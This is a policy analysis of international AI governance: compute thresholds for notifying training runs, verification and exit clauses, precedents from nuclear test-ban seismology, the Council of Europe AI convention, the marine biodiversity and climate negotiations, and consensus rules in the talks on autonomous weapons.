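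Together with the table, this limits the choice of threshold. A hidden facility of 10,000 chips, near the limit of what satellites can detect, could complete a run of 10²⁵ operations in a month and one of 10²⁶ in under ten months. Sales records help somewhat. Researchers at Epoch AI have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think much of the rest can be traced too, but that about a million chips would still be unaccounted for. They leave out consumer graphics chips and the legal and political obstacles to inspection, so the real situation is probably worse.

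How much developers must reveal depends on how much the rule demands. For most rules, according to Mauricio Baker and colleagues' *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), inspectors need to identify which models, data and code a developer used so that they can test them. A notification rule requires less disclosure, because inspectors need to know only that a large run took place and roughly how large it was. Belfield describes one method, in which an auditor sends cryptographic puzzles to randomly chosen chips. A chip that does not answer in time may be busy with an unreported run, and the auditor learns nothing about what the chip is computing.

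Baker and colleagues focus on computations that use thousands of chips for several months. At the speeds assumed above, 5,000 chips would perform about 1.6 × 10²⁵ operations in three months. Baker and colleagues' methods therefore suit a threshold near 10²⁵ much better than one at 10²².

Governments must also decide who receives the notices. A government could reasonably object to sending every notice to every party, because rivals could use them to follow its progress. It might still accept a secretariat that receives full notices and publishes only totals. A government that objects to any disclosure would reject this too, so negotiators need to know which objection they face.

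### Keeping the rule up to date

Developers keep finding ways to train an equally capable model with fewer operations. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the computing needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% range of 5 to 14 months, based on models published between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, the requirement fell by a factor of about 2.8 a year, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3. The rate since 2023 may be different.

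If the computation needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations when governments sign will take 10²⁶ ÷ 3², or about 1.1 × 10²⁵, two years later. Across the estimated range of the factor, the figure would be between 3.6 × 10²⁴ and 3 × 10²⁵. Under a fixed threshold of 10²⁶, developers could by then train the kind of model that worried governments without telling anyone. The original question therefore has to include how the threshold will be updated.

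Researchers disagree on whether updates should lower or raise the threshold. Scholefield and colleagues expect revisions to lower it as efficiency improves. Belfield describes thresholds that are meant to rise, so that they continue to affect only a few of the largest systems. A government that fears a particular capability, such as help with biological weapons, needs a falling threshold, while one that mainly wants to monitor whoever is in the lead needs a rising one.

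Proposals also differ on how often to revise the threshold and who should do it. Miotti and Wasil wanted the parties to meet in Geneva at least once a year, while Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler thought revisions might be necessary every couple of months. Diplomats could hardly renegotiate a number that often, so revising it every couple of months would mean handing the decision to a technical body, as the EU did with its AI Office. Governments could also write into the treaty that the threshold falls by a fixed factor each year unless the parties vote to stop it.

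A falling threshold eventually covers runs that are hard to detect. If it fell threefold a year, it would drop from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ in just over two years, and a barely detectable facility could finish a run of 10²⁵ in a month. Governments that choose this option would have to improve their monitoring on the same schedule or accept that the rule will become easier to break.

### Leaving the agreement

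Exit provisions cover how a rule ends and how a single state can leave it. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) surveyed older arms and environmental treaties and found none that lists conditions for ending the whole treaty. Their exit provisions mainly regulate a state's withdrawal before the treaty has achieved its purpose.

Finke then considered an AI treaty that limits the size of training runs and asked what should allow governments to raise the limit. He graded seven possible conditions on accuracy (whether the condition tracks the actual risk), ease of verification, respect for sovereignty, and precedent. No condition did well on all four criteria. A fixed end date is easy to verify and common in treaties, but it arrives whether or not the risk has fallen. Progress in AI safety research and in society's readiness tracks the risk best, but it has no agreed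 measure.

Finke recommends a five-year term, during which a new organisation works out the conditions for relaxing the limit. If the parties cannot agree on the conditions, they may extend the treaty for two years or let it end. A state could also withdraw on four months' notice after extraordinary events. The notice period is based on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre to date, so a member that saw an outsider start building a rival one could leave before it was finished. Construction speeds may change, which would affect this figure. Finke would drop the withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of catching up.

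Others would make the limits harder to lift. Aguirre has argued that nobody should ever develop certain levels of AI capability, which Finke reads as implying a treaty with no condition for relaxing it. Scher and colleagues would first require, among other things, a global AI project under international monitoring and an established consensus that methods for controlling superhuman AI work. Finke objects that governments might never create such a project, because few would want an organisation that powerful, and that any state whose membership was essential could keep the limits in force by not joining.

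A duty to notify burdens governments less than a limit does, so they may accept it for a longer term. They should still include an exit clause, because under Article 56 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a party to a treaty that does not mention withdrawal generally cannot withdraw unless the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it.

After this preparation, negotiators would receive questions like these. Must each party give 30 or 90 days' notice of any training run in its jurisdiction that it expects to exceed 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ operations, and does that total include post-training? Should the notice go to a secretariat or to all parties? Should the threshold fall by formula or by annual vote? Can a party leave the treaty after four months, or only after a year? Negotiators might reject all of these options, but they would know the drawbacks of each and who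 opposes it. They would still lack a tested way to check compliance, because most methods for AI are only proposals so far.

### The Group of Scientific Experts

When governments began to negotiate the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1994, they had a tested method from seismologists who had been meeting in Geneva since 1976.

An earlier attempt had gone badly. In 1958 experts from both sides of the Cold War met in Geneva to study whether they could detect secret nuclear tests. According to *The GSE Story* (Console, 2025), they largely agreed that tests in the atmosphere and the oceans were easy to detect, but an underground explosion produces seismic waves that can look like those of an earthquake. The British delegation proposed 160 to 170 land stations, which would correctly identify 90% of earthquakes at least as strong as a 5-kiloton explosion. Inspectors would have to investigate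 the rest. The Soviet Union estimated that there would be 20 such cases a year and the United States estimated 100, so the experts had not agreed on how many inspections to expect.

Governments never built that network. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground. *NORSAR and the Nuclear Test Ban*, a history of the Norwegian seismological institute by Ringdal, Mykkeltveit and Kværna, who worked there, says the scientific basis for verifying an underground ban did not yet exist.

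After another meeting of experts in 1973, two young Swedish researchers, Hans Israelsson and Ola Dahlman, concluded that occasional meetings would not produce concrete results. They wanted a permanent group with a clear political mandate. On 22 July 1976 the forerunner of the Conference on Disarmament created the Group of Scientific Experts and asked it to specify an international monitoring system, including the station network, data transmission, data-processing centres, and their costs. Experts from the United States, the Soviet Union, India and Pakistan attended early sessions.

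Dahlman (2013), in *How Can Science Support a Process Towards a World Free of Nuclear Weapons?*, recalls that governments limited the Group's mandate to seismic methods for political reasons. He adds that they did not see its work as a substitute for negotiations or a commitment to begin them. A government that opposed a test ban could therefore take part without conceding anything.

By March 1978 the Group had a basic design, with more than 50 stations, a system for exchanging data, and international data centres. Each station would routinely send a few measurements of every signal it detected, such as arrival time and strength. It would send full recordings, which were far larger, only when someone asked about a particular event. This suited a time when stations sent their bulletins by telex.

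The Group then tested the design worldwide three times, mainly with natural earthquakes, so it needed no nuclear explosions. In late 1984, 75 stations in 37 countries sent in their routine measurements. In 1991, a test of similar size added full recordings and direct computer links between data centres in Moscow, Stockholm, Canberra and the Washington area. After this, the Group divided the network into about 50 primary stations that would transmit continuously and about 100 auxiliary stations that would respond to requests, and it replaced the several data centres with one.

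The third test began in January 1995, while governments were already negotiating. Dahlman counts 60 participating countries, and Console counts more than 50. A prototype data centre in Arlington, Virginia, ran continuously for five years, and its reviewed bulletins listed 99,212 events.

Under their mandate, which the Acronym Institute reproduces, the negotiators were to take the Group's work into account. They "drew heavily" on its results, according to Ringdal and colleagues. According to Dahlman, the 1978 design became the basis of the treaty's monitoring system, and the seismic network served as a template for the system's other detection technologies. On 1 October 1996, weeks after the UN General Assembly adopted the treaty, operators rearranged the test network to match the treaty's seismic network as far as possible (Mykkeltveit and Baadshaug 1996). The treaty organisation's data centre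 in Vienna, which inherited the software of the prototype data centre, took over from it on 20 February 2000, according to North and Stead in *The GSETT-3 Experiment and the Prototype International Data Center*.

Governments kept one decision for themselves. The treaty's secretariat distributes data, but each member state judges whether another has broken the treaty.

The fullest accounts of the Group come from its own members, who have reason to rate it highly. But the continuity of stations, software and staff is documented, and it is good evidence that negotiators used what the Group had built. It is much less certain that they would have failed without it. Ringdal and colleagues say that the negotiators exploited a "window of political opportunity". The Group did not create that opportunity, and its basic design had been ready for 16 years by then.

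Governments can decline to be bound by a treaty even when they have an excellent way to check compliance. The UN General Assembly adopted the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty by 158 votes to 3, but 44 named countries must ratify it before it enters into force, and some of them have not. The US Senate rejected it in 1999. Since then, the treaty's monitoring network has detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests.

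### Where the comparison with AI fails

Seismic waves from an underground explosion cross borders whether or not the government responsible cooperates, but an AI training run produces no comparable signal. Outside observers can see only a building, its cooling equipment and perhaps its electricity use, which don't distinguish a small enough facility from other buildings. Monitoring AI would therefore depend much more on access that governments grant and can later refuse.

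A kiloton also meant the same thing in 1996 as in 1976, so the experts could spend twenty years improving a single design. The number of operations needed to produce a dangerous model falls every year, so an AI group would have to keep revising both what it measures and how it measures it.

The seismologists also knew what to look for. Governments had discussed a ban on nuclear tests since the 1950s, and under a complete ban any confirmed nuclear explosion is a violation, so nobody has to decide how large an explosion is acceptable. The limits on computing operations in proposed AI treaties differ by a factor of 1,000, and even a perfect count of operations would not show whether a model is dangerous.

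Earthquakes supplied plenty of test data that nobody owned. In AI, companies own most of the relevant chips, models and records, and they have commercial reasons to keep them secret. An international trial would need the companies' consent or an order from their governments.

AI is easier to monitor in one respect, because inspectors could follow the equipment before anyone uses it. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, three companies make the specialised memory for AI chips, and only ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing circuits. Governments could track new chips from the factory to the data centre, but this would not help them find chips already in private hands.

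The Group's practice of testing before negotiating could still work for AI. A few governments could agree that, for six months, they will notify one another of every large run at certain data centres. Like the seismologists, they could share a short report on everything and provide details only on request. The hosts would deliberately leave some runs out of their reports, and a mixed team of inspectors would try to find them. Such a trial needs no treaty, and it would show how often inspectors miss a hidden run, which negotiators would otherwise have to guess.

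## How deliberation is handed over to negotiators

In the handover, negotiators take up a deliberative body's output as the starting material for their talks. Until then, even a well-prepared question has no effect on a treaty. The handover was simple for the seismologists in Geneva because the governments that opened test-ban talks told their negotiators to take the Group's work into account, an instruction most deliberative bodies cannot count on.

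A handover has four parts. First, a body entitled to open negotiations, such as the UN General Assembly or the conference of the parties to an existing treaty, must be ready to receive the preparatory work, which otherwise usually doesn't lead to negotiations. Second, someone has to address a recommendation to that body, so that it has a proposal to accept or reject. Third, the body needs a deadline for its decision, or governments that dislike the proposal can ask for more study at every meeting. Fourth, some of the same people and text need to carry over, so that negotiators do not have to start the argument again.

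Few handovers have all four parts. Deliberation preceded formal negotiations on AI at the Council of Europe, on marine life at the UN, and on climate change, but each handover was organized differently.

### From a feasibility study to a convention on AI

In September 2019 the Committee of Ministers, through which the Council of Europe's member governments take decisions, set up an ad hoc committee on AI, CAHAI. Under its terms of reference, the Council of Europe's *Ad hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAHAI)* (2019), it was to examine the "feasibility and potential elements" of a legal framework for AI based on the organisation's standards on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. CAHAI had no authority to negotiate, and its mandate expired on 31 December 2021. Each member government had one vote, while observers such as the United States, Canada and Japan could attend but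 not vote. The committee had about €114,000 a year for meetings, plus one and a half secretariat posts.

CAHAI first produced a feasibility study. The study's options included updating existing treaties, for instance with a protocol to the European Convention on Human Rights, and writing a new binding treaty, according to Digital Watch's *Council of Europe's CAHAI adopts feasibility study on AI legal framework*. A Council of Europe meeting report records that some members wanted the first chapter not to mention a legally binding response, to avoid favouring any option. Others replied that merely listing options would give CAHAI no guidance.

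Those who favoured caution seem to have prevailed. The first chapter of the Council of Europe's *Feasibility Study* (2020) calls for a "legal response" to AI without saying that it should be binding. The Council of Europe's *The feasibility study on AI legal framework adopted by the CAHAI* reports that more than 200 members, participants and observers discussed the study online in December 2020, and that CAHAI adopted it. The study's request to the Committee of Ministers was modest. According to MediaLaws' *Council of Europe's artificial intelligence expert committee CAHAI adopts feasibility study*, it asked for an instruction to work out the elements of a framework, which could include a binding instrument.

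A year later CAHAI was much more direct. At its last meeting it adopted the Council of Europe's *Possible elements of a legal framework on artificial intelligence* (2021), which recommends to the ministers a legally binding instrument that applies across all sectors. The paper also lists what the instrument should contain, from definitions and individual rights to bans and supervision, giving future negotiators an outline to draft from.

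The ministers had already created a successor to CAHAI, the Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI), whose terms of reference took effect on 1 January 2022. Under those terms, set out in the Council of Europe's *Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI)* (2021), CAI was to "establish an international negotiation process" and deliver a legal instrument by 15 November 2023. CAHAI's paper was on the agenda of the Ministers' Deputies, the ambassadors who do the Committee of Ministers' regular work, for 16 February 2022, six weeks after CAI formally came into existence.

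CAI's terms of reference still left open whether the framework would include a binding instrument, saying only that it "can be composed of" one. According to the Council of Europe's *List of Decisions* (2022), CAI first met in Rome in April 2022, heard CAHAI's chair present the paper, and unanimously recommended a binding instrument open to non-member states. On 30 June, the Committee of Ministers told CAI to proceed on that basis.

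Many of the same people served on CAHAI and then on CAI. CAHAI's chair, Gregor Strojin of Slovenia, became CAI's vice-chair. CAI's new chair, Thomas Schneider of Switzerland, had sat on CAHAI's nine-member bureau (Council of Europe, *CAHAI*). In all, five of CAI's nine officers came from that bureau. Some outside experts also took part in both committees, including Rotenberg, as he notes in *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* (2025). CAI asked Schneider to write a draft before its second meeting, so someone who had helped run the deliberation wrote the first treaty text.

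The Committee of Ministers adopted the convention on 17 May 2024, six months after the original deadline.

### What survived the negotiation

The Council of Europe's treaty (2024), which opened for signature in Vilnius that September, covers most of the subjects in CAHAI's paper but often imposes weaker duties.

| Subject | CAHAI's paper, 2021 | Convention, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Binding, and open to states outside Europe | The same |
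| Private companies | Covered in the same way as public authorities | Each party chooses between applying the treaty's principles to them and taking "other appropriate measures" |
| National security | Left for further discussion | A party need not apply the treaty to it |
| Research and development | Covered; bans might extend to it | Outside the treaty until a system is available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law |
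| Risk classes | Several, such as low, high and unacceptable | None; measures vary with the severity and probability of harm |
| Bans | Possible for uses that pose an unacceptable risk | Each party assesses the need for a ban on uses that it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law |
| Official decisions that rely on AI | A right to human review, with exceptions | No such right; people must have effective procedural safeguards under existing law |
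| Contact with an AI system | A right to know, and to choose a human | Parties "seek to ensure" that people know, where appropriate |
| Whistle-blowers | Protection | No article |
| Follow-up | A committee of the parties | A conference of the parties, with regular national reports |

CAHAI had favoured a mixture of direct rights for individuals and duties for governments, but the convention mostly requires each government to "adopt or maintain" measures. The Council of Europe's explanatory report (2024) says that a government may satisfy this with existing laws and that no provision is meant to create new human rights. CAHAI had also asked for at least six definitions, but the convention defines only "artificial intelligence system", using wording the drafters took from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries.

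Not every difference in the table weakens what CAHAI proposed. CAHAI itself had asked only for the "possibility" of a ban, as a last resort when nothing else would reduce the risk. The main change is that CAHAI wanted the treaty to set objective criteria for bans, while the convention leaves the judgment to each government.

The change on private companies is larger, because two parties to the same treaty can now have different duties. Norway and the European Union have declared that they will apply the treaty's principles to companies, while Ukraine has chosen other measures. On national security, CAHAI had noted "possible difficulties" and left the question to the negotiators, who answered it with an exemption. A deliberative body that leaves its hardest question open should expect negotiators to choose the answer that is easiest for them.

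For frontier AI, the exemption for research and development matters most. The questions in the notification example all concern a training run, which happens before anyone can use the model. The convention does not cover that stage unless the testing itself could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. CAHAI also wanted research to remain free as a rule and had not proposed controlling training in general. It only wanted governments to consider extending bans to the development of systems with unacceptable risks.

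Some participants thought the negotiators had conceded too much. CADE's *Council of Europe opens AI convention for signature* reports that the EU's data protection supervisor called the treaty a missed opportunity and feared that foreign business interests had put pressure on human rights standards. The supervisor had staff in the EU's delegation, so this criticism came from a participant in the negotiations. But CADE's claim that negotiators significantly weakened the text refers to the treaty's original version, not to CAHAI's paper.

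The convention is not in force. *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, an entry in the Dutch government's treaty database on Overheid.nl, lists 21 signatories, including the United States, Britain, Canada and Japan, but only one ratification, by the European Union on 15 May 2026. The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three from Council of Europe members, according to the encyclopedia article *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. The EU is not a member of the Council of Europe, so its ratification counts towards the five but not the three. China took no part in the negotiations and has not signed.

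### Marine life beyond national waters

Nearly two thirds of the ocean lies outside any country's jurisdiction, and the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea has few specific rules for protecting the animals and plants there. In November 2004 the General Assembly created an open-ended working group to study the problem and indicate possible options. The group first met in February 2006.

For five years delegates could not agree on what the main problem was. Developing countries wanted a share of the profits from marine genetic resources, such as genes from deep-sea organisms that companies use to develop medicines. The European Union mainly wanted protected areas on the high seas. The United States, Japan and Russia were among the states that doubted the need for a new treaty.

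In 2011 the working group found a way to combine these demands. It recommended that the Assembly start a process on four subjects, to be treated "together and as a whole":

- marine genetic resources, including how to share the benefits
- protected areas and similar measures
- environmental impact assessments
- help for developing countries with skills and technology

Because the four subjects formed a package, the EU could not get protected areas and postpone benefit-sharing, nor could developing countries do the reverse. The doubters could accept the package because the recommendation did not promise a treaty. It mentioned better use of existing agreements as well as the "possible" development of a new one.

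The working group's deadline came from the Rio summit on sustainable development in June 2012. Supporters failed to get negotiations started there, but governments promised to decide on a new instrument before the end of the Assembly's 69th session, in September 2015. The Assembly then asked the working group to advise on the scope, parameters and feasibility of such an instrument. After three more meetings, the group recommended a binding agreement in January 2015. The Assembly accepted this in resolution 69/292 that June, three months before the deadline.

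Before convening a conference, the Assembly sent the matter to a preparatory committee, which met four times in 2016 and 2017. The committee produced two lists, one of elements on which most delegations converged and one of the main disagreements. This in effect continued the deliberation, but governments had by then committed to ending the process with a treaty text. The conference began in September 2018 and, after a two-year delay caused by the pandemic, adopted the agreement on 19 June 2023. The agreement devotes one part to each of the four subjects in the 2011 package. It entered into force on 17 January 2026, almost twenty years after the working group's first meeting.

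### A climate dialogue that could not negotiate

The climate case had the least promising mandate. In December 2005 the parties to the UN's climate convention met in Montreal. The Kyoto Protocol's limits on developed countries' emissions ran only to 2012, and its members opened talks on what would follow. The United States had refused to join the Protocol. It did belong to the wider convention, but its government opposed negotiating any new commitments under it, and its delegation walked out of one session over a proposal for a dialogue among all the convention's parties.

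The Americans accepted the dialogue after the others had limited it. The decision described it as a non-binding exchange of views, without prejudice to any future negotiations or commitments, and specified that it would not open negotiations leading to new commitments. Over the next two years governments held four workshops, on development, adaptation to climate change, technology, and markets. Two facilitators, one from a developed and one from a developing country, reported to the annual conference of the parties, and the governments did not have to agree on a text.

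In December 2007, in Bali, that same conference opened formal negotiations among all parties, including the United States and the large developing countries. It created the "Ad Hoc Working Group on Long-term Cooperative Action" to finish them by 2009, taking the last part of the group's name from the dialogue's title. The American delegation at first rejected a late change to the wording, but joined the consensus after other delegations criticised it in the open meeting.

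The handover at Bali succeeded, but the negotiations that followed did not produce the treaty many governments had hoped for. At Copenhagen in 2009, the conference only took note of a political accord that a smaller group of leaders had drawn up. Governments adopted the Paris Agreement in 2015 under a separate mandate from 2011.

| Forum | Years spent | Output | Trigger for negotiations | Receiving body |
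|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAHAI | 2 (2019–2021) | A feasibility study, then a recommendation for a binding instrument with a list of elements | The end of CAHAI's mandate and the ministers' decision to create a successor | CAI, a new committee with many of the same officers |
| Working group on marine biodiversity | 9 (2006–2015) | The package of four subjects, then a recommendation for a binding agreement | The 2015 deadline that governments had set at Rio | A preparatory committee, then a conference |
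| Climate dialogue | 2 (2005–2007) | Facilitators' reports on four workshops, with no agreed recommendation | The end of Kyoto's targets in 2012, and new scientific findings | A new working group under the climate convention |

### Did the forum cause the negotiation?

A forum causes a negotiation if governments would otherwise not have opened it, or would have opened a very different one.

The official explanatory report on the AI convention somewhat overstates CAHAI's role. It says that the Committee of Ministers took note of CAHAI's final paper and then instructed CAI to write a framework convention. That is accurate for the instruction of June 2022, but CAI already had a mandate to set up a negotiation, which took effect before the Deputies were due to consider the paper. The ministers may well have known what to expect from the paper, since their own governments sat in CAHAI and the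 feasibility study was a year old. Still, the dates rule out the possibility that they decided to negotiate because they had read the final paper. The paper could more plausibly have influenced the later choice of a binding instrument.

CAHAI's influence on the content is also hard to isolate. Many of the paper's elements reappear in the convention, but they were widely shared by then. The European Commission had proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, with its own risk classes and prohibited uses. The explanatory report lists that law among the texts the negotiators took into account, along with principles from the OECD and UNESCO. A negotiating committee without CAHAI's paper might have arrived at a similar list. But it would have lacked a group of officials who had already worked together for two years, and it might have needed longer than the 25 months CAI took from its first meeting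 to the convention's adoption.

The marine working group is the plainest example of prenegotiation and has the best claim to have shaped the negotiation that followed. Its members worked out the package of four subjects themselves, after years in which neither main bloc could get its own item accepted, and the package determined the structure of the treaty. It is less clear that the members also changed their minds about whether to negotiate. By 2011, the EU and the developing countries wanted a treaty, but the doubters gave way four years later, shortly before a deadline that heads of state and ministers had accepted at the Rio summit. There might have been no treaty without both the package and the deadline.

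The climate dialogue has the weakest claim to have influenced the negotiations that followed. The Bali decision opens by responding to the findings of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's fourth assessment, published that year. Governments also knew that they needed a new agreement by about 2009 if enough states were to ratify it before Kyoto's targets expired. Both pressures would have existed without the workshops. The dialogue may still have helped by keeping the United States and the large developing countries talking to each other for two years, while the only formal talks concerned a protocol that the United States had rejected. The public record does not show how much this mattered in Bali.

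All three cases are known because negotiations followed, so they cannot show that the four parts of a handover make negotiations likely. Testing that would require a comparison with forums that had the same parts but did not lead to negotiations. Some parts are not necessary, however, since the climate dialogue had no agreed recommendation and the marine group had no deadline for its first six years. All three forums reported to the parent body that had created them, which could open negotiations without another body's approval. These parent bodies were the Committee of Ministers, the General Assembly and the conference of the parties.

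### What a disclaimer buys

Governments that fear a treaty often agree to discuss one only if the mandate rules out any commitment. The climate dialogue's mandate did this explicitly, while CAHAI's did it implicitly, since a committee that examines "feasibility" might conclude that nothing is feasible. The expert group on autonomous weapons has worked under a similar mandate, to formulate elements of an instrument without prejudging what kind of instrument it would be.

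Such a disclaimer makes it easier for governments to take part. The United States risked little by attending the climate dialogue, and it sent a delegation. It was then the largest emitter among developed countries, and without it the dialogue could have contributed little to discussion of a global agreement. Delegates can also explore a package that they could not propose officially, because doing so does not commit their governments.

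But when attending commits a government to nothing, its attendance is not evidence that it is willing to go further. If a mandate includes a disclaimer that discussion does not imply negotiation, a reluctant government can cite it whenever someone proposes the next step. It can attend every meeting, praise the exchange of views and ask for another round. The marine working group met for nine years on roughly these terms. The theory of cheap talk predicts this problem. A government that wants a treaty and one that wants to delay it will both accept the disclaimer, so accepting it does not show which of the two a government wants.

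In all three cases, something outside the discussion limited how long governments could delay. CAHAI's mandate had an expiry date, so the ministers had to extend it, replace it or let the subject drop. For the marine group the limit was the promise made in Rio, and for the climate parties it was the end of Kyoto's targets. These limits made it harder to put off a decision but did not determine what governments would decide. A government that still opposed a treaty would have to do so openly.

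This suggests separating two promises that disclaimers usually combine. A mandate can leave the substance entirely open, including whether there should be a treaty, and still require the parent body to make a decision by a set date. Governments came close to this at Rio, where they promised to decide about a new instrument but not to create one. A very reluctant state might refuse even that, because having to decide by a set date would embarrass it. In Montreal, the United States would probably have rejected a dialogue that ended with a compulsory vote on negotiations, and the other states would then have had to choose between dropping the deadline and going ahead without the United States.

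Disclaimers can also apply after negotiations begin. Resolution 69/292 provided that neither taking part in the marine negotiations nor their result would affect the legal position of states outside the Law of the Sea convention. The United States, one of those states, took part. This disclaimer caused no delay because it protected a specific legal interest and left the negotiating mandate unchanged.

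Wide participation in the AI convention led to concessions later, in its contents. Eleven non-member states joined the talks, according to the explanatory report. They had no vote in CAI, but they had influence because the convention could become more than a European treaty only if some of them signed it. The convention lets parties choose how to address private companies and exempts national security, and both provisions make it easier for such states to join. Five of the eleven have signed, but none has ratified. The United States and Israel signed on the opening day, Canada and Japan in February 2025, and Uruguay that September.

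## Consensus, voting and the talks on autonomous weapons

A deadline can force governments to decide something, but the decision depends on how many of them must agree. A deliberative body can finish its work by adopting a report by consensus, which any member can block, by voting, or by letting the chair write a summary that nobody has to approve. The talks on autonomous weapons, which began in 2014, operate by consensus. In November 2026 they led to an agreement to write an instrument, but governments left open whether it will be binding.

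### Consensus, a vote or a summary

Governments that fear the outcome of talks are more willing to join under a consensus rule, because they can block anything they dislike. The United States and Russia both oppose a binding treaty on autonomous weapons, yet both have attended the talks for years and want them to stay in their current forum. If a majority could outvote them, they would have less reason to send their military lawyers and engineers, and other governments would learn less about how these weapons work. Attending is even easier when the talks produce only a chair's summary, because a government can disown all of it.

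Votes leave the clearest record of where governments stand, because each one present has to choose yes, no or abstention. Supporters can also word a text sharply because they don't need their opponents' approval. Under consensus, delegates often settle on wording that each side can read differently, and the result does not show which governments were content and which merely kept silent. A chair's summary can describe a disagreement frankly, but readers cannot be sure which governments accept it.

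The effect on compliance is harder to judge, because a recommendation contains no obligations that a state could break. In later treaty talks, others can cite a text adopted by consensus against any participant, and the rhetorical pressure that Schimmelfennig described depends on such earlier commitments. An outvoted government can answer that it never agreed, and any government can say this about a summary. Consensus loses this advantage if the text is so vague that almost any conduct fits it, or if governments attach their own interpretations when they accept it.

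### The arithmetic of a veto

The convention under which governments discuss autonomous weapons has 128 parties. If each party had a 0.99 probability of accepting a certain text, independently of the others, the probability that all of them would accept it would be 0.99¹²⁸, or about 0.28. The text would therefore fail 72% of the time, even though each state was almost certain to accept it. For the text to have an even chance, each state's probability of accepting it would have to be about 0.995.

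A two-thirds majority requires only 86 of the 128, which changes the odds completely.

| Probability that each state accepts | All 128 accept | At least 86 accept |
|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 88% | Practically certain |
| 0.99 | 28% | Practically certain |
| 0.95 | 0.1% | Practically certain |
| 0.75 | Practically impossible | 98% |
| 0.60 | Practically impossible | 6% |

Consensus is easier to reach than the table suggests because governments do not decide independently. Allies consult each other, regional groups agree on common positions, and a small delegation may follow a larger one. If the 128 states formed 13 blocs, each accepting with the same probability of 0.99, all would accept 88% of the time. If all 128 decided as a single bloc, they would accept 99% of the time.

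Consensus is also harder in real talks because some governments are more likely to object than others. For a given average probability of acceptance, the chance that all accept is highest when every state's probability is equal. Suppose 125 states are certain to accept and three each have an even chance. The average is still almost 0.99, but the text now passes only 12.5% of the time if the three decide separately, and 50% if they all make the same choice. A concession that wins one state's support can also lose another's. If every change that satisfies Russia makes the text unacceptable to Brazil, no draft will pass, even if each would accept half the drafts on offer.

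The calculation also treats the text as fixed, but delegates keep rewriting it until nobody objects. A veto therefore usually leads to a weaker text rather than an open failure, which is roughly what happened in the talks on autonomous weapons.

### Twelve years of talks

The 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons restricts particular weapons, such as booby traps and blinding lasers, through separate protocols. Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack a target without further human intervention, want to add a protocol on them. The convention's parties held three informal expert meetings from 2014 to 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. At a 2016 review conference, they replaced these meetings with a governmental expert group open to all parties, which has met since 2017.

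In 2019 governments agreed on 11 guiding principles, including that international humanitarian law (the law of armed conflict) applies to these weapons and that humans remain responsible for their use. Both points largely restated existing law.

The next review conference, in December 2021, made no further progress. According to Stern's *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter*, the parties acknowledged the 2019 principles and sent the subject back to the expert group. The American delegation said it preferred a non-binding text. The Swiss delegation, also speaking for Germany, regretted that some countries were abusing the consensus rule to block changes. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2021) spoke of "missed opportunities" but was confident that governments would find a path to a binding instrument in 2022.

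They did not find one. In November 2023 the parties instead gave the expert group a more specific task, which required consensus: to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, had ten days of formal meetings a year for three years. In 2024 he put forward a "rolling text", a draft that he revised as delegations commented on it.

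By December 2025 the group had provisional agreement on part of this draft. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) includes the proviso that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus". Negotiators like such a rule because they can concede one paragraph without losing leverage over the others. But it keeps every paragraph open until the talks end, so a government can wait and reopen a provisionally agreed point when the others are short of time.

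### The agreed elements and what delegates cut

The group's final session began on 31 August 2026. In den Bosch told delegates that they had to deliver a set of elements, "Nothing less, but also nothing more", according to an automatic United Nations (2026) transcript. The delegates adopted their report on 4 September.

For the first time, governments had agreed on what a lethal autonomous weapon system is. They also agreed that complying with the law of armed conflict requires "control and human judgment". They listed measures to reduce risks at each stage of a weapon's life and to keep people accountable for its use. In den Bosch called this a "monumental result" when he presented it a week later. His speech and the replies are in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an unofficial, machine-generated transcript.

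To reach agreement, the group gave up some of the text's strongest provisions. In a working paper before the session, the ICRC (2026) had singled out two passages in the draft. One prohibited the use of autonomous weapons whose effects nobody could anticipate and limit as the law requires. The other required the weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. Brazil's delegate said afterwards that references to reliability, predictability and traceability had been in every earlier version and were now gone, and that the group had also weakened the prohibitions. Austria's delegate complained that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute. France was more positive but regretted the lack of rules on legal reviews of modified systems and on how far a system may change the limits of its own mission.

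Consensus also left the meaning of the text unsettled. According to a second United Nations transcript, which covers part of the last evening, in den Bosch read out his understanding of the definition before the group adopted it. He said that the definition depends on what a system can do, not on the purpose it was designed for, and that the group had considered proposals based on purpose but not adopted them. He would hardly have needed to say this if the paragraph allowed only one reading. The other delegations did not negotiate his explanation, so it has much the same standing as a chair's summary.

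Turkey's delegate then set out the conditions on which his government would join the consensus. Turkey read the elements as creating no new obligations, and "must" as referring only to obligations each state already has. It also said the group's work should not be a step towards a legally binding instrument or the basis for one. In den Bosch promised to put this on record. He then suspended the meeting and "stopped the clock", a diplomatic fiction that lets a session run past its official end. Delegates adopted the report later that evening.

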